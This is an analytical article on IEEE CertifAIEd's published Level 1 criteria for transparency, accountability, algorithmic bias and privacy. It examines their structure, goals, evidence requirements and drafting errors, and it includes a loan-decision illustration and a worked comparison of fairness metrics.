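# The IEEE CertifAIEd criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy

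## What the criteria are and how they are built

IEEE CertifAIEd is the IEEE Standards Association's program for certifying the ethics of AI products. The association is the standards-writing arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. An organization that wants the CertifAIEd mark opens its system and much of its management to IEEE-authorized assessors, who judge both against criteria for four properties: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The full set of requirements for one property is a criteria suite. IEEE calls the thing under assessment an autonomous intelligent system (AIS), which may be a product, a service or a larger system.

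In 2022 IEEE published the top level of each suite in a separate document, which it called an "ontological specification". These four documents are the most detailed public account of what a system must satisfy to be certified.

### From Ethically Aligned Design to CertifAIEd

The program grew out of a broader IEEE effort on AI ethics that began in October 2015. Clara Neppel, who directs IEEE's European operations, gives the chronology in *Trustworthy AI from Principles to Practice* (2022). The effort's main product was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long statement of principles for people who build autonomous systems. IEEE issued a first version in December 2016, a second a year later and a full edition in March 2019. A statement of principles gives an auditor little to check, and two more practical lines of work followed. One was the IEEE 7000 series of standards, launched in June 2016.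 The other was certification, for which IEEE says it has gathered input from stakeholders since 2018.

The certification program was first called ECPAIS, the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. In *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Vienna's municipal utilities company, writes that CertifAIEd builds on the work of ECPAIS. ECPAIS had reached the trial stage by September 2019. The bibliography of the bias specification lists two draft assessment reports from that month, one on a tool that sorts customer emails and one on a sentiment analysis tool.

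ECPAIS produced the transparency, accountability and bias suites. Privacy came in a second phase, and in February 2022 Neppel still listed only the first three under certification. Hessami (2024), in *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification*, reported that the program had added a fifth set of criteria, for "responsible governance". But as of 2026, IEEE names only the original three areas and privacy on the program's main page.

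### How the expert groups worked

Volunteers wrote the suites, working in one expert group per property. Nell Watson chaired the transparency group, Ozlem Ulgen accountability, Ansgar Koene bias and Patricia Shaw privacy. Ali Hessami, the program's process architect, was technical editor of all four suites, which partly explains why they look so alike. The members came from law, computer science, auditing, finance and organizational work, and most groups also had people from safety engineering. The groups varied a lot in size. Counting chairs and the editor, the transparency specification lists seventeen people and the privacy specification five, although the privacy suite has the most goals.

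The accountability, bias and privacy groups each held sixteen "ideas capture" workshops; the transparency specification gives no number. The workshops were held to build a schema for each property, a diagram of the drivers that strengthen it (numbered G1, G2 and so on) and the inhibitors that weaken it (numbered G1b, G2b and so on). IEEE maps both because good intentions often fail in practice, whether from staffing, management, the limits of the technology or resistance to cultural change.

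Each factor then became a goal with requirements beneath it. In an assessment, the organization has to show that it supplies the drivers and counteracts the inhibitors. If human oversight helps accountability, for example, the organization has to demonstrate human oversight. The transparency group identified the protection of trade secrets as an inhibitor, and the matching requirement forbids an organization to use trade secrets as grounds for avoiding transparency.

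| Suite | Drivers | Inhibitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability | 5 | 3 |
| Algorithmic bias | 6 | 1 |
| Privacy | 7 | 5 |

The numbers depend on what each group chose to list separately, so they don't measure how hard each property is to achieve. More than one thing surely works against avoiding bias, but the bias group put most of the dangers, such as moving a system into a new setting without retuning it, under the drivers.

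The documents also appear to contain text copied from one another. The bias specification describes its factors as contributing to "the quality of transparency", and the first row of the transparency table refers to "privacy" requirements. These slips are harmless in themselves, but they suggest that nobody edited the published text very closely, so an odd entry in a table may be a mistake rather than a deliberate choice.

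### What an ontological specification is

None of the four documents defines "ontological specification". "Ontological" seems to mean only that the document sets out which factors make up a property such as transparency. The specifications contain no ontology in the computer science sense, which is a formal description of concepts and their relations, usually in a language that software can process. Each is a PDF with about a dozen pages of front matter and explanation, the schema diagram (Annex A), a table of goals and requirements (Annex B) and a bibliography. IEEE says it published them to spread understanding of its criteria, and the program's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes them as an introduction.

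Each criteria document carries a notice that it is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD" and not a consensus document. Members of the activity that produced each document also reviewed it. IEEE supplies the documents "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate or complete. An organization that meets the criteria can therefore claim to have met CertifAIEd's criteria, but not to comply with an IEEE standard.

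IEEE does have standards on related subjects, and their names are easy to confuse with those of the four specifications. IEEE 7001-2021 covers the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7002-2022 covers data privacy, and P7003, still a draft when Hessami listed the series in July 2024, covers algorithmic bias. The series also includes IEEE 7007-2021, an "ontological standard" for ethically driven robotics, which is separate from the four specifications.

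IEEE released the specifications under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone share them with credit but not sell them or circulate altered versions. The accountability specification also has a line forbidding reproduction without written permission, which contradicts the license printed on the same page. The Creative Commons notice appears on every page of all four documents, so the extra line is probably a leftover.

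### Three levels, one of them public

The criteria form a hierarchy. Transparency and algorithmic bias have three levels, and accountability and privacy have two, but the specifications contain only Level 1. These levels indicate depth of detail and are separate from the low, medium and high impact levels, which determine how many requirements a system must meet. The abstracts of all four documents mention "up to three levels", which is true of the program but not of every suite.

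The missing levels matter because IEEE states that all the levels together make up the suite for the purposes of certification. An assessor's score for a goal also normally aggregates how well the organization has satisfied the "sublevel goals", which Level 1 does not list. The published tables show what subjects an assessment covers and what sort of evidence it calls for, but they do not give enough detail to reproduce the assessment.

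People get access to the lower levels through training and licensing. According to *Ready to lead an AI ethics assessment?*, IEEE's page for its Practical Assessment Master Class, trainees work directly with the "full CertifAIEd criteria suites", which should include every level by IEEE's own definition. The course costs $1,995. Applicants must either hold a CertifAIEd assessor credential or have passed the introductory professional course and its exam.

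IEEE also describes partnerships in which testing, consulting and certification companies sign a license and receive the assessment material. Individual lead assessors can buy an annual license, which costs new entrants $999, and use the specifications and the suites to carry out a lighter review. A company that applies for certification reviews the criteria while preparing, so it presumably sees at least the parts that apply to it.

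None of these routes makes the material public. According to the older IEEE page on the program, people who enroll in assessor training sign an agreement to keep the material confidential and use it only for training and evaluation. An outside researcher could pay to read Levels 2 and 3, but might not be allowed to quote them.

There is no sign of a public edition later than 2022. The drivers and inhibitors in Hessami's slides of July 2024 match the published ones apart from small changes of wording, and in January 2026 ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* still described the program as drawing on the Creative Commons specifications. IEEE may have revised the lower levels since 2022 without announcing it, but the public evidence suggests that Level 1 has not changed in four years, even though each specification warns that certification will diverge from current practice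 unless IEEE updates the scheme regularly.

### Reading an Annex B table

Almost everything of substance in a specification is in Annex B, which contains a table with seven columns. The example below follows one row, G1 (the governance goal), because all four suites begin with it. This version comes from IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability*.

The first column names and describes the goal, which for Accountability G1 covers the organization's capability, maturity, governance processes and good faith. The second column lists the ethical foundational requirements (EFRs), the individual things a party has to do. G1 has only one, which requires the organization to demonstrate a suitable and sufficient governance framework that secures both legal responsibility and ethical accountability. IEEE says it avoids more specific wording where it can, so that organizations can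 choose how to meet the requirements.

The third column marks each requirement N for normative, meaning mandatory, or I for instructive, meaning recommended. G1 is normative. Only two requirements across the four Level 1 tables are instructive, and both belong to the transparency goal on clarity of operations. One is to simulate the planned uses of a system before designing it, and the other is to model its interactions.

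The fourth column gives the impact level, which is high (HI) for this row, and the fifth lists the parties who owe the duty. The sixth sets out the evidence, and here the loose requirement becomes more concrete. For accountability G1 the organization presents:

- an organization chart with lines of responsibility, including the supply chain;
- named positions for risk management, data protection, legal compliance, stakeholder management and the system's ethical profile;
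- a minimum assessment of sector risks, possible harms, end users' needs and the supply chain;
- implementation of the local laws that bear on that assessment;
- overall legal compliance;
- participation in industry initiatives.

An assessor can read an organization chart in a few minutes, but a law firm might need months to reach a conclusion about "overall legal compliance" for a company operating in several countries. Level 1 does not specify how thoroughly an assessor should investigate this. Participation in industry initiatives is easy to prove but weak evidence of good governance.

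The last column explains how to measure the evidence. This row uses an overall finding (either there are no critical problems or some areas need attention) and a score from 1 to 5, where 3 is the typical pass.

Set side by side, the four versions of G1 show how far the suites agree.

| Suite | What the duty holder must show | Impact level | Duty holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A governance framework that secures legal responsibility and ethical accountability | Low | All five |
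| Accountability | The same, in the same words | High | All five |
| Algorithmic bias | Good will and the capability to deliver products with an appropriate level of bias | High | All five |
| Algorithmic bias (second requirement) | Enough resources to deal with bias in a time that fits the severity of its impact | High | Operator, maintainer, regulator |
| Privacy | A governance and oversight framework that puts ethical privacy into practice across the organization and the system's life cycle | Medium | All five |

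The first two rows are hard to reconcile. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* has the same requirement as the accountability specification and almost the same list of evidence, yet it marks the requirement as low impact. Taken literally, a low-risk system needs the governance framework for its transparency certificate but not for its accountability certificate. Neither document explains the difference. Two groups probably assigned the levels separately.

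IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* adapts the same evidence list to bias. Its second requirement calls for resources to address "an acceptable bias", which is probably a misprint, since the matching line under a later goal has "an unacceptable bias". The *Ontological Specification for Ethical Privacy* replaces the minimum assessment with certification to some other quality standard, an operations manual, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, and details of work with industry or regulators on privacy.

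### Who owes the duties

The letters in the duty-holder column stand for five roles, which all four specifications define in the same way.

- The developer (D) designs and builds a component or system, and answers for the ethics of that product and its supply chain.
- The integrator (I) combines components, often from several developers, then tests and installs the whole. It usually carries the duty for the complete system, and may rely on certificates from the developers. (The letter I means "instructive" two columns earlier.)
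- The operator (O) uses the finished system to deliver a service.
- The maintainer (M) monitors, services and upgrades the system, and may also dispose of it.
- The regulator (R) enforces laws and standards.

One firm can hold several of these roles. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model and runs it in-house would be developer, integrator, operator and maintainer, and would have the duties of all four.

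The regulator fits the scheme less well. It appears in every version of G1, so a public authority is formally required to provide a governance framework for each system. But a company that applies for a certificate has no power over its regulator, and Level 1 does not explain how an assessor would collect evidence from one. The letter R can therefore have little practical effect in most assessments.

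End users count as stakeholders but have no duties under the criteria. IEEE states this explicitly in the transparency, accountability and privacy specifications. The bias specification has no such statement, but its table gives end users no duties either. It also describes end users more broadly, as the people whom the system affects. That includes a job applicant rejected by a screening tool, who may never have used the software.

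All four specifications keep responsibility with the people and organizations that bring an AI system into being. The system itself is not a duty holder, because IEEE considers it "premature" to assign it any responsibility. This affects the evidence listed in the tables. Under the accountability goal on record-keeping, for instance, the evidence includes documents showing who is responsible for each stage of creating, maintaining and operating the system, and logs of who did what with it and when.

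## The transparency and accountability criteria

When a computer refuses someone a loan, they can reasonably ask whether software made the decision (transparency) and who is responsible if it was wrong (accountability). At Level 1, IEEE's transparency suite has 28 requirements and its accountability suite has 16, though parts of the two tables are identical.

### What IEEE means by transparency

IEEE defines ethical transparency as "a contextual set of values pertaining to transparency" plus the satisfaction of expectations of autonomy, self-determination and "self-selected communities/locum and intimacies". This definition is circular and doesn't specify what an organization should disclose or to whom. IEEE (2022) defines ethical privacy in the same sentence with one word changed. These expectations make more sense for privacy, since people need it to choose their communities and protect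 their intimacies. IEEE probably copied the transparency definition from the privacy one, even though the privacy suite came later.

The program had a better definition two years earlier. *Criteria for Addressing Ethical Challenges in Transparency, Accountability, and Privacy* (David, Goldenstein et al., 2020), a draft that adapted the program's method to COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, described transparency as full disclosure of a system's inputs, process, outputs and outcomes, in a form that a person with suitable education and experience can understand. Hessami and Watson, the technical editor and chair of the transparency group, were co-authors. The 2020 definition at least identifies the information and the audience, whereas an assessor using the 2022 definition has to work out what transparency means from the requirements.

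### The drivers of transparency

Clarity of operations (G2) follows governance. The organization needs a well-documented design overview that is open, accessible and attentive to users' needs, and it must provide a public summary. It must also specify how the system should operate during development, in trials and wherever people will use it. The evidence consists of design specifications, operating scenarios and manuals. Most engineering teams already have these, so the public summary is probably the harder part. However, nothing on the evidence list shows that the organization has published one.

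Ordinary users would notice the third goal most (G3, awareness of interaction). It concerns systems that "a reasonable person might confuse for a human being", such as a chatbot. The requirement beneath it is broader, because users must know whether a product has any AI element at all. They must also be able to opt out, and to challenge an AI decision "effectively and efficiently". As evidence the organization presents:

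- the information it gives users;
- the channel through which it gives that information before use;
- a way for users to acknowledge it or consent;
- an opt-out, such as speaking to a human operator;
- a mechanism for challenging decisions.

Terms and conditions count as an acceptable way to inform users, which weakens the duty considerably because few people read them. The evidence on challenges is also limited, since an assessor can tell from an appeals form that users can object, but not how long an objection takes or whether any has succeeded.

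G4 requires "complete confidence in total system behavior". No developer of a learning system can honestly promise that, and in the accountability specification IEEE assumes the opposite, that AI "will always have random errors". Most of the eight requirements under G4 are more realistic. The system should behave predictably in various environments, conform to its requirements when installed, and detect, log and correct deviations. Users should be told what to do when a deviation occurs and be informed of changes in behavior. The requirement that the organization communicate the "product's transparency confidence upholding design and features" is garbled.

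These criteria also include the most demanding requirement in the suite. The organization must log the system's behavior or outcome for every input and periodically send the logs to a central server for audit, even if the system is in the lowest impact class. An online service may do this already, but a phone app that processes speech on the device would have to start transmitting records it was designed to keep there, which could harm the user's privacy.

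Besides the logs, the evidence for G4 includes a user manual covering deviations, accuracy figures for each AI component and the whole system, unalterable records, and audit reports over time. IEEE sets no minimum accuracy. The list also includes a record of "consensus algorithm execution". A consensus algorithm lets several computers agree on one shared record, as in a blockchain. Most AI products don't use one and no requirement mentions one, so a group member may have had a particular kind of tamper-proof log in mind.

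G5 is about people taking back "meaningful control" from a system, but its requirements deal mostly with data. End users must be able to see how the system and its networks use their data and have a say in it. The organization must disclose internal and external uses, including sharing with third parties, and announce model updates that affect how it exchanges, stores, uses or secures data. The organization shows its policies for communicating changes, a map of the points where users can consent or opt out, and consent documents from before, during and after use. G5 then repeats the five items from G3.

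G5 also requires the system's architecture to avoid bias and discrimination and the system to be accessible to people with disabilities, but no item of evidence relates to either. The list includes disclosure of the deploying organization's major shareholders, which matches no requirement. Ownership can help explain whose interests a system serves, but it is unclear whether an assessor could fail a company for withholding this information.

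The last driver (G6) keeps transparency a priority throughout the system's life, including when ethical norms or technology change. Its first requirement is to include "accountability criteria/behaviors" in the system's ethical profile. The accountability suite has the same sentence, so the word "accountability" is almost certainly left over from copying. Neither document defines "ethical profile", which seems to mean a record of the ethical commitments that apply to a system. The organization must also map this profile to its own policies and values.

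### The inhibitors of transparency

Behavioral obfuscation (G1b) covers systems whose side effects on others are hidden, either by design or because nobody measured the effects. IEEE gives pollution as an example. The organization must log all behavior that may affect third parties and must not try to cover it up. If it finds concealment, it must disclose this and plan how to reduce the effects. The explanatory text extends this inhibitor to any attempt to deceive or manipulate people, but the table has no requirement specifically about manipulation. The evidence includes the absence of signs of a cover-up, which is weak support if the organization chose what to log.

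The inhibitor on liability (G2b) is unusually strict. Transparency must take priority over concern for legal exposure "at all levels of the organization", and legal counsel must commit to this priority in advance. Companies often disclose little because their lawyers fear that a frank account of a defect will help a claimant in court, so the requirement addresses a real cause of secrecy. But lawyers also have duties to their clients, and a general promise to put transparency first could conflict with those duties. Level 1 has no exception for legally privileged advice or for a case already in court.

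The same goal contains the worst drafting fault in the suite. One mandatory requirement reads in full "Presence of transparency-related legal cases of product", but the matching evidence is "an absence of any court cases". Taken literally, these contradict each other, because a company would need to have legal cases to meet the requirement but would have to show that it had none. IEEE probably meant that a company should disclose any such cases, or that it should have none.

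The absence of lawsuits would be a poor test. A new or obscure product may have none because few people use it, and a widely used one may attract a baseless claim. The other evidence for G2b is more useful: adequate insurance, details of past claims, especially those involving ethical issues, and a user manual that sets out who is responsible in different situations.

The rule on trade secrets (G3b) does not require a company to publish its source code. The evidence is a document explaining "choices and compromises", so a company can keep some information secret if it justifies doing so and generally ranks transparency above its intellectual property. An assessor has to decide how much secrecy is compatible with that ranking. The privacy suite is more accommodating to business, since one of its evidence items lets users get further information from a human only "within parameters of competition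 constraints".

### What accountability adds

IEEE defines ethical accountability as values and expectations "concerned with taking responsibility for actions, omissions, and outcomes" and for their ethical consequences. These include justice and redress, along with most of the list from the privacy definition. This definition has a clear subject, unlike the transparency definition, and it also goes beyond legal liability. IEEE is concerned that people will rely too much or too little on AI systems, question them less, and defer to them to avoid taking responsibility.

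David and colleagues had instead defined accountability as holding organizations and the people behind them to account. A company can take responsibility by itself, but someone else has to hold it to account. The 2022 suite includes some criteria for each, though most of the evidence comes from the company's own files.

The document contains some errors. For example, its introduction refers to "three key areas" of concern but lists five, probably because the sentence was written when the program had three suites.

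Clarity of operations (G2) requires the organization to analyze every intended mode of operation under various scenarios and specify it for design, deployment and maintenance. It requires the same documents as transparency, but the organization does not have to show them to outsiders.

Human oversight (G3) is central to the suite. People must understand the system well enough to intervene, and the organization needs a process for stopping it while people assess the situation. The organization must also guard against harmful intervention, which is sensible because an employee who can override a system can use that power badly. The evidence includes explanation tools built in from the design phase, a protocol for human intervention, and management's sign-off on the intended use and its risks.

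The amount of review depends on the system. For a chip in a thermostat or fire alarm, IEEE expects focused review at design and manufacture, with ordinary product liability covering later faults. Healthcare robots and automated decisions in banking, insurance and human resources need human review throughout the life cycle. Varying review by system is sound, but the fire alarm is a strange example of a system that needs little oversight, because people can die if it fails. IEEE seems to have based the amount of review on a system's sophistication, when the severity of a failure matters at least as much.

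Organizations also need a "black box" scenario protocol, which IEEE counts among the suite's innovations but does not explain at Level 1. In AI, a black box is usually a system whose reasoning people cannot inspect, so the protocol is probably a plan for what staff do when they can't explain an output. They might, for example, suspend the decision and refer it to a specialist. The term could also mean a recorder like an aircraft's, but the first reading fits better because the protocol appears among items about understanding and intervention.

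The goal on user interactions (G4) repeats the duties to inform users, let them opt out and let them challenge decisions. It adds that users must be able to understand the full terms and conditions and must be able to return to the site later to understand their previous interactions. The evidence list is the same as the one for transparency G3, and nothing on it would show that users can do either.

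G5, on the ethical profile, shares its requirements and evidence with transparency G6. The organization presents an ethical issues register, a tailored policy statement, plans for malfunctions, audit reports and any external studies. It also needs a section of its website showing that a human operator can challenge the algorithm's decisions. Assessors can interview employees, business partners, suppliers and, where relevant, clients, which is valuable because their accounts can contradict the written file.

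### Errors, records and rubber stamping

The first inhibitor of accountability (G1b) covers random errors in the system and systematic errors that people introduce by doing something wrong or failing to act. The organization has to manage both, along with their direct and knock-on effects on users and others. It must measure four things:

- how efficient and relevant its tests are throughout the life cycle;
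- how many incidents have occurred, how serious they were and how well it dealt with them;
- how quickly and efficiently it can carry out its emergency response;
- how quickly and efficiently its mitigation procedures work.

IEEE calls one form of emergency response a "red button" procedure, presumably a way to stop the system at once. Measuring its speed is a good idea, since a system making thousands of decisions an hour could do a lot of harm if a stop took two days to authorize. But Level 1 sets no maximum time, and the evidence list includes the procedure but not results from a drill. An assessor who wants to know whether the procedure works would have to request a timed test. The other evidence is test and incident records, a regularly updated risk matrix and a mitigation strategy.

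Besides the responsibility documents and user logs already described, the record-keeping inhibitor (G3b) requires organizations to record errors and malfunctions, along with what they did about them, and to keep reviewing system performance and the applicable legal and ethical standards. They must also have a remedial process for failures of accountability, such as an incident that no one took charge of.

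Rubber stamping (G2b) means following the letter of an ethical requirement with as little effort as possible, for appearance's sake. To avoid it, an organization needs an ethics policy that it can implement, measure and communicate publicly, and a board that regularly considers ethics. The evidence includes board minutes, annual reports, an ethical issues register, a designated person responsible for the policy, and attention to values in recruitment and training.

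A company could produce most of these documents without changing any decisions. Minutes, for example, can come from a five-minute discussion at the end of a meeting. The register is better evidence if its entries have dates, owners and outcomes, because an assessor can then pick a few and follow them through. IEEE also accepts questionnaires from business partners and interested third parties. These add an outside view, although a partner that depends on the company for business has a reason to answer favorably.

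### An illustration: an automated loan decision

Suppose a bank builds and runs a model that approves or refuses personal loans. IEEE lists "algorithmic banking" among the uses that need human review throughout the life cycle. The table applies the main published requirements to this model and gives examples of documents the bank could present.

| What the bank must show | Suite | Possible documents |
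|---|---|---|
| Applicants know beforehand that an AI system is involved | Both | Notice on the application page, record of consent |
| They can opt out and challenge a decision | Both | Procedure for transfer to a loan officer, appeals procedure |
| They know how the bank uses and shares their data | Transparency | Data notice that covers any credit bureau, map of consent points |
| The bank logs every input and outcome | Transparency | Decision logs, audit reports |
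| Trade secrets are not an excuse for avoiding transparency | Transparency | Written reasons for whatever the bank withholds about the model |
| Staff can understand the model and intervene | Accountability | Explanation tool, intervention and "black box" protocols, management sign-off |
| The bank handles errors quickly | Accountability | Test and incident records, timed emergency procedure |
| Named people are responsible, and the board pays attention | Accountability | Responsibility chart, board minutes, ethical issues register |

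Suppose that after an update the model misreads the income of self-employed applicants and wrongly refuses 200 of them. Under the transparency suite, the deviation should be visible in the logs, and the bank has to tell users about the change in behavior. Under the accountability suite, someone with authority stops automated decisions and sends applications to staff, and the bank records how long that took. The bank then has to deal with the wrong refusals and their consequences, such as a repair that an applicant could not pay for. The incident record should show who was responsible for the update and what the bank did next.

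The opt-out requirement is less clear. Users must be able to opt out of "using the product, service, or system", and a bank might argue that anyone who dislikes its model can go to a competitor. The example of speaking to a human operator suggests a stronger duty to offer an alternative within the same bank. That reading is more useful to applicants, especially if every competitor also uses a model.

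Neither Level 1 table expressly requires the bank to tell applicants why it refused them. The explanation tools under human oversight are for the people who supervise the system, and the public summary describes the system's design, not individual cases. An assessor could infer such a duty, since an applicant can hardly challenge a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it, and the lower levels may also state it. But on the published text alone, a bank could satisfy much of both suites without giving reasons for its refusals.

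### Overlap and objectivity

On its program page, IEEE sums up transparency as "clear, explainable design and operational choices" and accountability as "human oversight and responsibility for AI outcomes". The tables only partly follow this workable division between what people can know and who answers for the result. Both suites cover governance, clarity of operations, user awareness and the ethical profile, with nearly the same evidence each time. The transparency suite is distinctive mainly for its logging, data disclosure and limits on secrecy, while the accountability suite has the oversight, emergency response and evidence of board attention.

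*AI Certification* (2021), an outside assessment of the program when it was still called ECPAIS, recommended separate quality marks for transparency, accountability and bias so that the steps a company takes would match the goal more closely. IEEE kept the suites separate, but a company that has prepared for transparency or accountability can reuse much of its file for the other. This saves work, but it also means that holding both certificates provides less than twice the assurance of holding one.

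An assessor can check some requirements much more objectively than others. They can see directly whether a notice appears before use, an opt-out works or a register exists, and they can test logging by submitting a dummy loan application and looking for it in the log. Accuracy, incident counts and emergency response times are measurable, but without published thresholds someone still has to decide which figures are good enough. Requirements that use words like "adequate", "effective" or "reasonable and proportionate" depend mostly on judgment. Motives are the hardest to judge, such as whether a company really puts transparency ahead of limiting its legal exposure.

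The more detailed criteria don't remove this problem. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna* describes a pilot in which Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's utilities company, had an email-sorting system assessed against the accountability suite. The company had to address 43 criteria, some as technical as hyperparameter tuning (adjusting the settings that control a model's training) and others as broad as "avoidance of inaction, delay and indifference". It submitted a 150-page file that included meeting minutes, organization charts, screenshots and software details. The expert panel reported how far it thought the company had met each criterion.

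## The algorithmic bias and privacy criteria

IEEE accepts that a company can't make a system entirely free of bias, so the bias suite requires the company to examine the system's bias, justify what remains and keep it within limits. The privacy suite is more ambitious. It covers a system from design to disposal and aims to protect more than privacy law does.

### Harmful and justified bias

IEEE defines algorithmic bias as automated recommendations and predictions that "disproportionately favor" one stakeholder over another. A hiring tool that ranks women lower without good reason has a negative bias because it denies them fair access to employment. If the developer adjusts the tool to offset that effect, the adjustment is also a bias under this definition, but IEEE considers it positive and ethical.

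According to notes to the definition, some bias always remains because every input correlates at least slightly with protected characteristics such as race or sex, and because designers have to balance several aims, such as equal accuracy across groups and equal rates of false positives. IEEE therefore asks for "established boundaries of acceptance" for harmful bias. The program's one-line description of the suite in ADMIN Magazine mentions only preventing errors and unfair outcomes, so a customer who reads only that could mistake a bias certificate for a guarantee that the system treats every group alike.

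The organization must maintain an "acceptable bias profile", a term that IEEE never defines in the specification. It seems to mean the pattern of bias that a system shows in use, since the organization must prove that it maintains the same profile in each context. "Bias profile" has another meaning in IEEE 7003-2024, the standard on algorithmic bias that came out in January 2025. IEEE's working group says the standard "centers around the Bias Profile", which DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025) describes as a record of decisions about bias, risk assessments and mitigation throughout the life cycle. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) introduces a third version, the quantitative "Data Bias Profile", but says it still needs to be expanded and formalized. A file in the style of IEEE 7003 would be good evidence for an assessor,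 but even a complete file can describe an unacceptable system.

### Purpose, context and protected characteristics

After governance, the organization must specify the system's purpose, domain and intended users (G2). It must also set a performance threshold for normal tasks and look for systemic biases, both positive and negative. Evidence includes test results against the threshold and documents showing where biases arose and what could reduce them. A system could meet the threshold overall and still perform badly for a small group.

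G3 forbids organizations from moving a system to a new context without aligning and tuning it locally. All earlier guarantees and tests "must be revisited". Suppose a company trained a hiring tool on applications in Germany and wants to use it in Brazil. School names, career paths and the mix of applicants all differ, so the German test results are weak evidence of how fair the tool will be there. The company has to present logs of local tuning and results on local data. It also needs channels for the affected communities to give feedback in their own languages.

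This requirement is one of the best in the suite because it addresses a common cause of failure and leaves evidence that an assessor can check. But at Level 1, IEEE doesn't define what counts as a new context. A different country surely counts, while a second office in the same city may not. IEEE 7003 could help, since its scope includes guidance on setting and communicating the boundaries within which an algorithm is valid (IEEE, 2024).

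The feedback channels are weaker than the direct consultation with stakeholders that the specification's explanatory text describes as necessary to avoid unjustified assumptions about their priorities. Feedback usually comes from people already affected by the system, and the table does not expressly require consulting stakeholders before design.

G4 allows the use of protected characteristics if the organization can justify it. The organization must list the characteristics the system uses, explain why their use is appropriate in context and show that it explored alternatives. It must also describe what it expects would happen if the system did not use those characteristics. IEEE's example is medicine, where male and female patients may need different procedures.

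A second reason for using these characteristics is to counteract discrimination through other factors. A hiring model that penalizes career breaks may disadvantage women even if it never receives an applicant's sex, and the developer needs data on sex to discover this. Regulators and affected citizens must have access to the documentation. However, the duty to list characteristics covers only those the system uses. A company that removes sex from its data does not have to list it, although career breaks may still act as a proxy for it. The search for systemic biases under G2 should reveal this if the company does it well.

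### Monitoring, correction and secrecy

Some bias appears only after launch, so G5 requires monitoring throughout the life cycle and an intervention plan for when bias becomes unacceptable. The plan must specify what triggers an intervention and how staff start one. The organization presents:

- an assessment of its monitoring method, such as simulation results;
- the triggers, with reasons for the bias thresholds it chose;
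- evidence of how monitoring will work after deployment;
- contract clauses that specify who is accountable if monitoring fails;
- a process or log for user complaints;
- successful tests against benchmarks.

The contract clauses are useful because a developer and an operator can otherwise each assume that the other is watching.

G6 covers the organization's ability to correct the bias it finds. Staff need the skills to identify and respond to bias, people need a clear way to report it, and the organization must include it in its risk and impact assessments. Records of performance before and after a correction are the strongest evidence, since they can show that the correction failed.

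G6 is less carefully drafted. It repeats G1's duty to provide resources and G5's intervention plan, and its last requirement appears to break off after "Ensure that the system sustains contextually". IEEE's description of the goal mentions "compensation mechanisms", which could mean payments to people the system harmed or technical adjustments that offset a bias, but no requirement covers them. The demand for "the same bias profile" in every context also fits poorly with G3, because the reason for local tuning is that contexts differ. The demand makes more sense if it means that the organization must keep bias equally acceptable everywhere, even if the figures vary.

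The only inhibitor (G1b) is a lack of transparency in the process. The organization may not obscure parts of the process that affect bias, and it may not use intellectual property to block an investigation. This is stricter than the transparency suite's rule on trade secrets, which allows justified compromises. The organization also may not use secrecy, intellectual property or "sensitivity" to refuse a request for access, and its response must be understandable to the person who asked.

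The ban on citing sensitivity goes too far if taken literally. An outsider investigating a medical system might ask for its training data, and the hospital would have good reason to withhold patients' records. Level 1 doesn't specify who may make a request or how an organization should protect third parties. An assessor would presumably accept anonymized data or supervised access.

### What a fairness metric can settle

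The published criteria don't name a fairness metric or set a numerical threshold. The organization chooses its own thresholds and justifies them. In an undated article for IEEE, Usha Jagannathan, who works on AI products at its standards association, describes four common metrics but gives no passing values. Two of them, disparate impact and demographic parity, compare how often different groups get a favorable outcome.

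Suppose the hiring tool screens 400 applicants, and suppose for now that there is a reliable way to know who is qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 50 | 25 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 10 | 15 |
| Total shortlisted | 60 | 40 |

The tool shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The disparate impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Demographic parity requires equal rates, so the tool misses it by 10 percentage points.

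Equalized odds, the third metric, gives the opposite result. It compares the true positive rate (the share of qualified applicants the tool shortlists) and the false positive rate (the share of unqualified applicants it shortlists) across the sexes. These rates are 50% and 10% for both men and women, so the tool meets equalized odds. The results differ because a larger share of the men are qualified. When that is so, a tool can satisfy both metrics only if it shortlists qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. The result also depends on how applicants were labelled "qualified". If the label comes from past managers who underrated women, equal error rates would hide the managers' prejudice.

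Jagannathan's account is imprecise in a few places. A disparate impact ratio of 1 indicates only equal selection rates, not "no bias" as the article puts it. If the tool shortlisted 60 women but only 10 of the 50 qualified ones, the ratio would be 1, but a qualified woman would have a 20% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 50% for a qualified man. The article also equates the false positive rate with specificity, which is 100% minus that rate, or 90% here. Equalized odds does not ensure equal accuracy either. In the table, the tool classifies 70% of the men and 80% of the women correctly.

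The fourth metric, counterfactual fairness, concerns whether a prediction would change if a person had a different attribute. Switching "female" to "male" on an application is a poor test because it leaves proxies such as career breaks unchanged. A proper test also has to model how the attribute affects the other inputs.

Under the bias suite, a ratio of 0.67 would not by itself determine whether the hiring tool passes. If the company had set its trigger at 0.8, it would have to intervene and record the result. If it had set the trigger at 0.6, it would not have to intervene, but the assessor would have to judge its reasons for choosing 0.6. The ratio also doesn't show whether the difference is justified, or whether disparate impact was the right metric. IEEE's description of G1b mentions specifying metrics in advance, which would stop a company from picking the most flattering one afterward,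 but the listed requirements don't include this.

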